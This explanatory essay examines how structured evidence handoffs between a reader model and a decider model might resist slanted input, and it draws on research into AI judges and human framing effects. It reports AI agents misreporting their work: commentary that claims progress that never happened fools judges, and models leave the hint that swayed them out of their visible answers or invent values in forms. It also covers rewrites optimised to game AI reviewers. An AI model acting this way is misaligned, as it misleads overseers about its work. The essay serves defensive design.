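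*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that a claim such as "Sold 50k+ units" lowered shopping accuracy by 18.5% to 24.5% in every model it tested, so better models may not solve the problem. The agents in the simulated market could ask each business about its menu and prices, which may have given them better evidence for their choices.

Whether a schema blocks these cues depends on its fields. If it records only price, capacity and material, the award and the invented customers never reach the decider, and a rewritten description yields the same values as the original. A field for units sold would pass on the popularity claim. A field for durability from 0 to 10 would move the problem to the reader, which has to choose the score after reading the sales talk.

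AI reviewers of scientific papers give the clearest evidence that wording alone can move a verdict. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, rewrote papers while leaving all experiments, figures, equations and results untouched. Their system could recast the abstract, the discussion and the account of earlier work. It read the AI reviewer's comments after each attempt and kept the changes that improved the review, for at most eight rounds:

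| Reviewer | Score before | Score after | Papers that gained at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

In one case, the reviewer first objected that a paper used only two datasets. The rewritten paper called the same datasets "complementary data regimes", which the reviewer listed as a strength, and the score rose from 3 to 6 out of 10.

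Some of the gain may reflect clearer writing, which a reviewer may reasonably reward. An ordinary revising agent, which was not trying to game the reviewer, achieved more than half of the improvement with both Claude models. But tidying the prose and tables helped less than changing how the paper presented its significance. The scores also still depended partly on the research itself. When a paper had a concrete gap in its experiments, its score tended to stop rising at around 5.0 to 5.5.

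The effects are smaller when nobody optimises against the reviewer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, took 120 anonymised conference submissions and rewrote each in opposite directions along six dimensions, such as how boldly it claims novelty. Stressing a paper's favourable comparisons raised its score by 0.29 points on average, and playing them down lowered it by 0.30. More cautious claims of novelty cost 0.35 points. (The rewriting models had instructions to preserve the science, but software checked only items such as citations and equations, so some content may have changed too.)

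Averaged over all six dimensions, toned-down rewrites left GPT-5.5's scores almost unchanged but lowered Claude Sonnet 5's by about a third of a point. A strict review prompt lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but didn't make the reviewers consistently less sensitive to rhetoric.

Yang and colleagues' rewrites did not change the number of datasets, the methods compared or the measured results, so a form that recorded only those facts would be identical before and after. It would leave out the phrase "complementary data regimes". But a reviewer also has to judge whether the work is new and whether it matters, and most of the successful rewrites targeted those judgments. If the form includes a novelty rating, the reader who fills it in faces the same rhetoric that swayed the reviewer.

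Persuasive language can sway AI judges even when a question has a definite answer. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), all 14 AI judges tested gave incorrect mathematical solutions higher scores when persuasive language was added. The effect persisted when the judge compared two solutions side by side. A schema that admits only the equations would exclude this language, and software could then check many of the steps.

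### An agent's account and the record of its actions

Developers also use models to grade other agents. These models judge material that already comes in two parts: a record of the agent's actions and what was on the screen, and the agent's own account, its chain of thought. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrites the chain of thought in 800 runs of web agents and leaves the record unchanged.

In one run, a user wants a hotel from March 30, but the agent clicks on March 31. In the original commentary, the agent says that it needs to select March 30. In the rewritten commentary, it says that it has selected March 30 and that the system has confirmed the date. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks the first version as a failure and the second as a success, although both versions show the click on March 31.

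Invented progress of this kind raised the false positive rate, the share of failed runs that the judge passes, by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and one other judge. A confident tone alone raised it by 5 to 10 points. The judges that interpreted screenshots best, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, were harder to fool.

Removing the agent's commentary prevents it from misleading the judge, but it also made judges miss real successes, with recall falling by up to 13 points for o4-mini. A list of clicks can be hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was trying to do. Warning the judge not to trust the commentary kept that context and cut the rise in GPT-4o's false positives from 27 points to 18. A rubric, in which the judge lists the task's key requirements before grading, helped less consistently. Across these safeguards, the judges that were hardest to fool also recognised the fewest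 real successes, so the safeguards may mostly make a judge stricter rather than better at telling success from failure.

In a side experiment that resembles a handoff, GPT-5-mini wrote a caption for every screenshot, and GPT-4o judged from the captions instead of the pictures. Commentary that invented progress raised GPT-4o's false positive rate from about 23% to 41% with captions, and from 29% to 56% with screenshots. Captioning helped somewhat, but it replaced only the screenshots, which were the reliable part of the evidence, and the judge still read the misleading commentary in full.

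A better handoff might contain only the requested date and the date the agent clicked, which software could take directly from the record. Comparing them would be trivial. The commentary could still help a reader find the relevant click, as long as none of its claims counted as evidence. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would preserve recall.

### Wording, layout, order and names

Some cues affect a judge even when nobody is trying to persuade it, and layout is the easiest of these to remove. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that four of five judges strongly prefer answers with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. A fixed schema removes this cue because it puts every source in the same layout.

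Using the same layout for all the evidence matters. *Format as a Prior* (2025) gave models identical facts as tables, networks of linked facts and encyclopedia summary boxes, and the models favoured the tables. They were also better at taking two sources into account when both had the same format, which is a reason to put all the reviews through one schema rather than mix extracted scores with raw quotations.

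The evidence on order is mixed. *Judging the Judges* found that order had almost no effect when a model compared two answers, and the strongest models in Bansal and colleagues' market chose about equally among three businesses in a list of search results. But when businesses made offers one after another, every model took the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases, and some never waited for a second. A reader could collect all the offers and pass them on together, which would remove the advantage of answering first. The order of the list could still matter, as the JSON experiment shows, so software should shuffle it and repeat the choice.

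A schema for evidence can't correct a slanted question. *FramingQA* (2026) asks nine models the same questions with different built-in assumptions, some pointing to the right answer and some to a wrong one. Models with strong average accuracy almost never got every version of a question right. Whoever writes the schema can also introduce a slant. For example, "What went wrong with this kettle?" presupposes a fault, so a reader may look for one.

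Very short handoffs carry their own risk. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the selection and wording of Chinese news headlines sway models from four families, and that adding the body of the article reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. A one-line hint from a reader is similar to a headline because the decider can't see what it leaves out.

The stated source of a text can affect a model's judgment more than the wording does. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. The models rated each statement without a source and under nine attributions, most of them false. Without a source, average agreement was generally above 90%. When the prompt attributed the statements to "a person from China",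 agreement fell in all four models. For the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, it fell by 6.2% overall and by 24.4% on international politics. DeepSeek rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China".

A schema with no author field hides the author's name from the judge, but the model that fills in the schema may still see it. That model could then give the statement a lower score because of the name and pass the bias on to the judge. To prevent this, software would have to remove the name before any model reads the text.

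### Whether extraction is a judgment too

The most serious objection to structured evidence is that the reader must decide what counts as evidence, so it can be persuaded just as the decider could. Qu and colleagues think cleaning the input helps but cannot guarantee a sound verdict.

A reader can also slant its report without stating anything false. *JANUS* (2026) measures how models distort factually grounded text when they write with a goal. Two small models showed framing effects of 0.19 and 0.23 when each sentence was scored −1, 0 or 1 for slant. A larger model, used as a second scorer, put the effects at 0.29 and 0.32. An honest reader has no such goal unless an attacker takes control of it and supplies one. The tested models wrote free text. A typed field leaves no room for tone, but a reader can still choose which facts to enter.

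Distortion may begin before anyone reads the evidence. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) rewrites claims persuasively before a system searches for evidence. With one search method, the share of the relevant evidence that appeared in the first five results fell by 8 percentage points on one benchmark and 12 on another. If a reader searches with the seller's own phrases, the selection of evidence will be biased even if the reader records it in a neutral schema.

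An AI judge can extract the evidence well and still reach a bad verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges list the evidence for and against a claim and then rule on it. They can rule that the evidence is mixed, but they often pick a side anyway. In most of these cases, the judge had listed evidence against its own verdict, though two open models did so less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. The judges failed to use evidence they had listed, and a handoff can't prevent that unless software checks the verdict against the list.

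Having one model both interpret the situation and judge it can make its judgments worse. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* asked its judge to restate the situation first, and in one version recall fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The judge also performed worse overall, which is consistent with it checking the answer against its own reconstruction. This gives some support for using a separate reader, although the judge would then depend on the reader's reconstruction.

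The objection is strongest for ratings and weakest for facts that someone can check against the review, such as a report of a broken lid. With a schema of small, checkable facts, the reader has less to judge, though it still chooses which facts to include. The decider then has more evidence to weigh, including any false reports.

### Several readers and hidden names

If one reader can be swayed, a developer might use several and take a majority vote. Suppose each reader gets a case wrong with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority of three is wrong with probability

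3p²(1 − p) + p³

If three readers each err independently with probability 0.3, a majority vote lowers the error rate to 21.6%, but if that probability is 0.6, the vote raises it to 64.8%. Voting reduces random errors, but if a slanted review fools each reader most of the time, adding readers makes the wrong verdict more likely.

*Gaming the Judge* tested a similar remedy, using repeated verdicts from the same model. When the commentary was merely confident, going from 4 votes to 32 reduced the relative increase in GPT-4o's false positives from about 23% to 15%. When the commentary described invented progress, the increase fell only from nearly 93% to about 84%. Readers from different companies might make more independent errors, but Yang and colleagues found that rewrites optimised against one AI reviewer also worked on others.

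Reading each source separately addresses a different problem by stopping one review from influencing how the reader scores the rest. The median in the earlier kettle example relies on the scores being independent in this way. None of these experiments measures how much separate reading reduces the effect of slant.

The effect of blinding is the best measured, because an experiment that adds a name also shows what removing it would achieve. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, adding a prestigious affiliation lowered accuracy in judging papers by as much as 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, so hiding affiliations should prevent that loss. Germani and Spitale's results are harder to interpret because they measure agreement, and higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. Blinding also hides only identity, and rhetoric still changed the scores of the anonymous papers in Li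 and colleagues' study.

Sometimes the source is useful evidence. A shopper should know whether a reviewer works for the manufacturer or ever owned the kettle. A handoff can keep that information without naming the reviewer, such as with a yes-or-no field for confirmed purchase. The shop's software can fill in the field from its sales records, so neither the reviewer's prose nor the reader's opinion affects it.

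## Whether fixed evidence prevents invented justifications

A decider that judges from a handoff works with a fixed list of evidence, so a designer can number the records and require every reason to cite one. Suppose a shopping agent's decider receives these four records:

| Record | Product | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Glass kettle | One reviewer still uses it after three years |
| 2 | Glass kettle | One reviewer calls it "fairly quiet" |
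| 3 | Steel kettle | The lid broke after four months |
| 4 | Steel kettle | One reviewer likes the colour |

It orders the glass kettle. Its explanation could then go wrong in any of these ways:

| Reason given for the order | Fault |
|---|---|
| "It has a five-year guarantee [5]" | There is no record 5, and no other record mentions a guarantee |
| "It resists limescale [2]" | Record 2 exists, but it is about noise |
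| "The steel kettle's lid broke after four months [3]" | Record 3 supports this, but the decider would have ordered the glass kettle anyway, because it came first in the list |

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation, each of which rules out one of these faults. The model must have received the cited document, the document must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement.

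Software can look up a record's number to check that it exists, and can search the record for the exact words of any quotation in the reason. A person or another model has to judge whether the record supports the reason, because that depends on meaning. The complaint about the lid passes both checks, because record 3 reports a broken lid. Someone has to remove record 3 and run the decider again to find out whether that report led to the order.

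*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) turns this test into a score:

CAS(d, c) = Pr(c | d present) − Pr(c | d removed)

Here d is a cited document and c is a claim that the model generates. The same calculation works for a decision. If the decider orders the glass kettle in 92% of runs with record 3, the broken lid, and in 90% without it, the score is 0.02. A score this low suggests that the broken lid mattered little, but it can mislead when reasons overlap. If the three-year report and the broken lid would each have been enough alone, removing only one changes nothing. An auditor therefore has to try combinations of records, which is practical with a short handoff because four records have only 16 combinations.

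### How often models go beyond their documents

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark measures whether models stay within the evidence they receive. Each model gets a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that needs a long answer, and it must answer from the document alone (*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, 2025). When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the benchmark, the best model scored 83.6%.

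*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the same tasks but replaced the AI judges that mark the answers. Under the new judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of 15 models, at 74.2%, while GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1% and o3 36.2%. Two newer models scored lower than their predecessors, with Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0% and GPT-5.1 at 50.0%.

An answer fails if it contains a single unsupported claim or is too vague to be useful, so these scores don't mean that a quarter or more of the models' claims were invented. If an answer makes 20 claims and each has an independent 98.5% chance of being supported, it passes about 74% of the time.

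The judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 answers. The published precision and recall imply that the humans accepted 252 answers and rejected 68. GPT-5 passed 22 of the answers the humans rejected and failed 69 of those they accepted. Gemini passed 35 and failed 42. Checking one reason against one short record should be easier than checking a long answer against a long document, but a developer who uses a model to check whether the record supports the reason should still expect it to miss some faults.

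### Citations added after the answer

A model may write an answer it learned in training and then cite whichever passage seems to match. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. To look for it, they gave questions to Command R+, a model trained to write answers with citations, along with five Wikipedia passages for each question. They then added a few words from each answer to a passage that didn't support it and asked the question again.

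When Wallat and colleagues added the words to a passage on an unrelated subject, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases. When they added them to a relevant passage that the model had previously ignored, the model cited it in 57% of cases. The 57% is the share of these altered passages that the model cited. It doesn't show how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, although the paper summarises the result as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful.

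*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the Ledger article was still there. The model switched citations in this way for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set that used other web pages.

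As a control, they also checked how often the model cited the same passages without the added words. It never cited the passages it had ignored, so the rates above are due to the added words. They also altered passages that the model was already citing for some other sentence. The model had cited all of these before the change and cited 79% to 90% of them afterwards, so these high rates are not evidence that the added words attracted citations.

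Rewarding models for correct answers didn't improve their citations. Three search agents that other teams had trained this way from the same model were no better at citing, and one was slightly worse. The study could have detected an improvement of about seven percentage points. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of their results. Once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model told to answer from the passages can cite them there, so it might be following its instructions rather than post-rationalising.

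Handing fixed evidence to a separate decider doesn't prevent invented justifications, because the decider can still draw on what it learned in training. If it already associates a brand with quality, it can choose that brand's kettle and then find a record to cite as the reason.

### Whether models state what influenced them

Other experiments give a model a misleading hint and check whether its explanation mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before a final answer. It paired 498 exam questions with six kinds of hints, such as one that appeals to the model's tendency to agree with the user. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of those cases, the model mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in its visible answer. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B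 to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

An auditor who keeps the thinking text could catch these cases, but some influences don't appear there either. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which patterns such as the position of the right answer swayed models that never mentioned them in their reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any explanation leaves something out, and a model might notice an option because of the hint but accept it for the reasons it gives. A model may also mention a hint that had no effect, so searching for the hint's words can mislead in both directions. This is a fair objection to using such tests as a complete measure of honesty. But a shopper would still want to know that a "Sponsored" label had drawn the agent's attention to the glass kettle, even if the agent's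 stated reasons were sound.

Separation should help here, because a handoff with no field for sponsorship keeps the label from the decider. But if the label leads the reader to record more good points about the sponsored kettle, the decider could explain its choice honestly without knowing why the evidence favoured it. None of these experiments split the agent into a reader and a decider, so they don't measure how much the restriction helps.

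### Choosing the evidence first

Some designs try to prevent invented reasons by making the model select its evidence before it writes. In selection-inference, which Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins proposed in 2022, the model picks facts from the material and then, in a separate step, draws a conclusion from those facts alone. It can use that conclusion as a fact in the next round. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) applies a similar idea to longer texts. The model selects short passages from its sources and then writes from them, so each sentence comes with its citation. The text was about as good as what existing methods produced, or better, and the shorter citations cut the time people needed to check facts by almost 50%.

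More recent tests show that selecting evidence before making a prediction doesn't guarantee that the evidence supports it. In *EviDial* (2026), three models made 87 predictions about depression, and all three got the same 42 right. Of those 42, only 8 had sufficient evidence for the right answer, while 6 had sufficient evidence for the opposite answer. Requiring a decisive quotation before each prediction did not reduce the share of correct predictions that lacked support, since the requirement can't supply missing evidence.

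A stricter procedure called the Tribunal covers all three faults to some extent. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested it on 300 real claims, each with a fixed packet of evidence:

1. Two models independently propose findings for or against the claim, each with a quotation.
2. Software checks that the quotation appears in the cited passage.
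3. An auditor, another call to a language model, judges what the quotation establishes without knowing which side proposed it or what it was meant to show.
4. Software admits the finding if the auditor's reading matches the proposed one and no further rule blocks it.
5. Software derives the verdict from the admitted findings, or abstains if they don't settle it.

The findings determine the verdict here, because software computes the verdict from them. It is still uncertain what led the auditor to interpret each quotation as it did.

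Using the same small model throughout, the researchers compared the Tribunal with a single judge and with a majority vote over five readings:

| Method | Correct, of 300 | Decided either way | Decisions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Vote of five | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Tribunal | 164 | 166 | 78% |

A method can be correct without deciding, because "not enough information" is the right answer for some claims. The Tribunal was about as reliable as the others when it decided, but it abstained on 132 claims, and the single judge was right on 63 of those. Using the Tribunal's verdict where it reached one and the single judge's verdict elsewhere gave 195 correct answers, about the same as the vote of five, at a similar cost. Accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer the Tribunal to voting, though the Tribunal does leave a list of findings that somebody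 can inspect.

That list can still be wrong. The researchers also gave the single judge and the Tribunal packets that contained only passages written for other claims. The single judge still decided 43 of the 300 claims, and the Tribunal decided 38. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The Tribunal refuted it with a genuine quotation about a prank website called React 365, which came from a fact-check of an unrelated news story. The quotation passed the software's check, and the auditor took it to be about the source of the vegan claim. A larger auditor rejected it. (Of the 38 verdicts, 28 were correct, so some of the other passages may have been relevant by chance.)

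Strict checks also reject good reasons. Another claim said that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, while the packet held three figures between 8% and 11%. Three single judges refuted the claim, but every version of the Tribunal abstained because a rule blocked comparisons with figures for a period the claim did not state.

In a companion paper, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues measured this drawback for an ordinary judge. Their software had several conditions for accepting a verdict, including that the judge had marked at least one passage as supporting it. When the evidence was easy to find, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims, and the judge had received all the evidence it needed on 33 of them. Of those 33, the judge itself abstained on 15, and the software overturned a definite verdict on the other 18. On real-world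 claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six percentage points, to 65.0%.

In one case, the judge correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refuted a claim about Labor Day, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. The software found no passage marked as supporting the claim, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information". It caught a real inconsistency, but the new verdict was also wrong.

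### When the evidence runs out

Invented reasons are most tempting when the evidence doesn't settle the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls evidence sufficient if it gives a definite and plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The evidence becomes sufficient if another passage says Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. The definition doesn't require the evidence to be true.

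In one study, models declined to answer less often when they were given documents. The rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of that drop is expected, since the documents are meant to help models answer, but the models often gave wrong answers when the documents were insufficient. They also gave right answers in 35% to 62% of such cases, partly from memory and partly by guessing. A test that marks only the answer would count these as successes, even though the documents didn't support them.

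Models trained on examples with the answer "I don't know" still answered wrongly more often than they abstained. Using a separate model to classify whether the evidence was sufficient worked better. Combining its output with the answering model's confidence to help choose which questions to skip raised the share of correct answers, among the questions answered, by 2% to 10%.

Those models are all old now, but a related weakness persists. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Setiawan (2026) found that telling small models to abstain works well when evidence is missing but not when it is misleading. A reader told to abstain may therefore do so when it finds no review of a kettle's durability, but may still answer when it finds a vague or irrelevant one.

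### Forms that demand an answer

A structured handoff can make this worse by leaving no place to admit ignorance. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked 13 models how people were reacting to a social media post. The models could see that it had 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, so any description of people's opinions was an invention. Usman asked for the answer in prose, in a form where every field allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank, and in a form where every field required a value. The table shows how often the models invented a reaction:

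| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight smaller open models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost always recognised that it had no evidence when it answered in prose, but always made something up when the form required a value. Haiku and Opus did better on the last form mainly because they refused to fill it in and usually replied in prose, which would break a program that expects a form. An instruction not to infer people's feelings made no difference to four of the six models tested with required values.

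How often a model invents a value depends heavily on the type of field. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in a form about a customer's phone call that had no transcript. It invented the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a fixed list, in all 20 trials. It invented complaints in 3 trials. It never invented a representative quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in that field.

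Typed handoffs ban free text to block an attacker's commands, but the ban also blocks an honest reader's caveats. If no review mentions durability and the form requires a score from 0 to 10, the reader might enter 5. The decider can't tell this from a 5 based on the reviews, and the software will include it in the median.

Allowing "unknown" as a value in every field barely weakens security. A score from 0 to 10 carries at most 3.46 bits, and adding "unknown" as a twelfth option raises that to 3.58. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) recommends the same approach for maintenance reports. If a motor overheated and the report gives no cause, the model should record the cause as unknown rather than assume that the cooling system failed.

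The option to answer "insufficient evidence" helps only if the model uses it. In Usman's experiment, GPT-5.5 and Opus usually did, but most other models rarely did. When software forced five open models to follow the form exactly, they never chose "insufficient evidence" for the crowd's mood or left the themes and sample reaction blank. They sometimes chose it for how controversial the post was, after inventing everything else.

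More recent models use the option more readily, and some use it too much. In *EarthRecord* (2026), agents answer questions about satellite images, and every field accepts "insufficient evidence". When that was the right answer, ten of twelve models gave it in at least 30 of 36 runs, though Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 5. But GPT-6 Astra also gave it in 38.8% of runs on recognition questions that had an answer, mostly without looking at an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. Developers therefore have to count unnecessary "unknown" answers as well as invented ones.

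Enforcing the form can reduce accuracy too. *ExtractBench* (2026) repeated 210 extractions using three providers' structured-output modes, which are supposed to guarantee a valid form. With large and complex forms, the modes sometimes produced fewer valid results than a written instruction alone, and accuracy could also fall. With only the instruction, a model that had trouble with one part could skip it or leave it blank and still get the rest right. The modes worked well for simple forms, so a handoff with a few fields, each with an "unknown" option, should avoid most of these problems.

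### False records that pass every check

An invented value in the handoff looks the same as a real one. Suppose a reader handles the untranscribed call and enters "frustrated" as the customer's mood in record 2. The decider sends the case to a manager and explains that the customer is frustrated, citing record 2. The record exists and supports the reason. If an auditor removes it and runs the decider again, the decider no longer involves the manager, so the decision did depend on the record. If the handoff counts as the evidence, the explanation meets all three of Wallat and colleagues' conditions, even though the reader invented the customer's mood.

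Someone therefore has to check both the handoff against the source and the reason against the handoff. If each record includes a quotation and its location, software can confirm that the words appear there. The quotation can stay in an opaque variable so that the decider never reads it. This check would catch a recorded mood with no supporting quotation, but the React 365 case shows that it would miss a genuine quotation about something else.

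Another remedy is to let the judge read the original sources. In the companion paper by Pavlíček and colleagues, the judge reads the original passages and never sees the search component's notes, so a mistake in the notes can't become evidence. But in an agent that reads untrusted material, this would expose the judge to the hidden commands and slanted language that the handoff is meant to keep out.

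A separate checker with no tools could read the source instead and tell the decider only whether each record is "supported" or "not supported". But the checker would still read the attacker's text, so a command that causes the reader to enter a false value might also cause the checker to approve it.

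## Framing and separation in research on human decisions

Psychologists were measuring how the form of evidence changes a verdict long before anyone built a handoff. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and another group of 155 read about deaths:

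| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 are saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 die | 1/3 chance that none die, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so both groups had the same two options. The wording alone changed the share of people who chose each option by 50 percentage points.

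Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life adds less value than the one before. In a later version of the theory, they estimated that a gain of x is worth about x^0.88 and a loss of x about −2.25x^0.88. Those estimates come from choices about money, but they show how the reversal works. Leaving aside the theory's adjustment of probabilities, the values are:

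- Lives saved: the certain option is worth 200^0.88 ≈ 106, and the gamble ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 93.
- Deaths: the certain option is worth −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439, and the gamble ⅔ × −2.25 × 600^0.88 ≈ −418.

The certain option wins in the first case and the gamble in the second, although nothing about the disease has changed.

### The size of the effect

Later studies have repeatedly found the effect, but it is usually smaller than in the original experiment. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) describes a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies that used similar problems. On average, 63% of people chose the certain option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss, a gap of 22 percentage points. A 2022 project varied the problem systematically, replacing human lives with money, animals or crops and changing the numbers, probabilities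 and layout. The gap averaged about 26 points and appeared under almost all of these variations.

Researchers often report such gaps as d, the difference between two groups divided by the spread of individual answers. Kühberger estimated d at 0.31 in 1998 and at 0.52 in a 2018 update that corrected for unpublished studies. A replication project that counted every laboratory's results found 0.60, and a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found a very similar figure. A d of 0.60 corresponds roughly to 36% of one group and 64% of the other choosing an option.

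Other kinds of framing have weaker support. Whether a message tells people what they gain by acting or what they lose by not acting makes little difference to how persuasive it is (d of about 0.10). For moral judgments, McDonald et al. (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an effect of 0.50 when different people read each wording, but also some evidence of publication bias.

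Researchers also dispute whether the two wordings mean the same thing. In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel found that most people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain option better than the gamble. When he wrote "exactly 200", the effect vanished. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) also removed the ambiguity but still found a framing effect, so Mandel's explanation is probably incomplete. His finding is still a good reason for a handoff to state whether a number is exact or a minimum.

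### Frames that survive in structured facts

A schema can remove adjectives from the evidence, but the names of its fields can still frame it. In the disease problem, a field for survivors would reproduce one wording and a field for deaths the other, even though each contains only a number. For the kettle, "still working after three years: 8 of 10" and "broken within three years: 2 of 10" are two ways of stating the same fact.

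An obvious remedy is to state both the gains and the losses. Kühberger describes a 2001 experiment in which the political scientist James Druckman told participants that, under the certain option, 200 people would be saved and 400 would die. The framing effect disappeared. It isn't clear whether this was because people read both words, "saved" and "die", or because they saw both numbers, but a handoff can easily include the words and the numbers.

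Reference points are harder to neutralise because any comparison needs one. Tversky and Kahneman describe a gambler who has lost $140 at the races and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot. Compared with the money the gambler has now, the bet offers a gain of $140 or a loss of $10. Compared with what the gambler had that morning, it offers a chance to break even or a loss of $150, which makes the risk more tempting. A "discount" field similarly sets a reference point for a shopper. A $45 kettle may be $15 below its list price and $10 above the cheapest kettle that would do the job, so including only one of those fields in a schema determines the comparison.

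The categories used to present evidence can also frame it. In a study that Tversky and Kahneman report, a vaccine cuts the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as fully effective against one of two equally likely virus strains than when it was described as effective half the time. A form with a row for each strain would show "100%" in one row.

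The order of the facts matters because, according to query theory, people first search their memories for reasons favouring one option, which makes reasons for the other harder to recall. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 27 papers. The frame influenced which reasons people considered first, and when experimenters changed that order, the effect of the frame on choices fell from 0.92 to 0.39. Controlling the order therefore reduces the framing effect but doesn't eliminate it.

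Omission is the most difficult case. Software can convert between equivalent descriptions, such as 200 saved and 400 dead. But many frames emphasize one consideration over another. In Kühberger's example, a writer can present aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a question of public spending. Neither description implies the other, so software can't derive the missing one. A handoff that records a kettle's price and durability but not its noise has this kind of frame.

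Splitting a decision into parts can create a frame as well. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices on one page and asked them to look at both before answering:

| Choice | Options | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: gain $240 for certain. B: 25% chance to gain $1,000 | A, 84% |
| Second | C: lose $750 for certain. D: 75% chance to lose $1,000 | D, 87% |

The most common combination, A with D, gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked B with C, which is better because it has the same odds but a larger win of $250 and a smaller loss of $750. When another group was shown the combined odds and amounts, all 86 people chose B with C. An agent that gives its decider one choice at a time could make the same mistake, for example by choosing the best kettle and then the best stand when a different pair would be better and cheaper.

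### Collecting evidence and combining it

Research on prediction has a closer counterpart to the reader and the decider. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting things such as who would do well in training or commit another crime. An expert could weigh the information about a person and reach an overall view (clinical or holistic combination), or a fixed formula could turn the same information into a prediction (mechanical combination). Meehl treated how information is combined as a separate question from how it is collected. For example, a formula can include an interviewer's impression, recorded as a number, and an expert can form an overall view from test scores.

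Jack Sawyer's 1966 review classified 45 studies by how the data were collected and how they were combined. Mechanical combination predicted as well as or better than experts' overall judgment, however the data had been collected. Predictions were best when a formula combined both human observations and test scores. Sawyer concluded that experts may contribute most by recording their observations in a form that a formula can use and leaving the final prediction to the formula.

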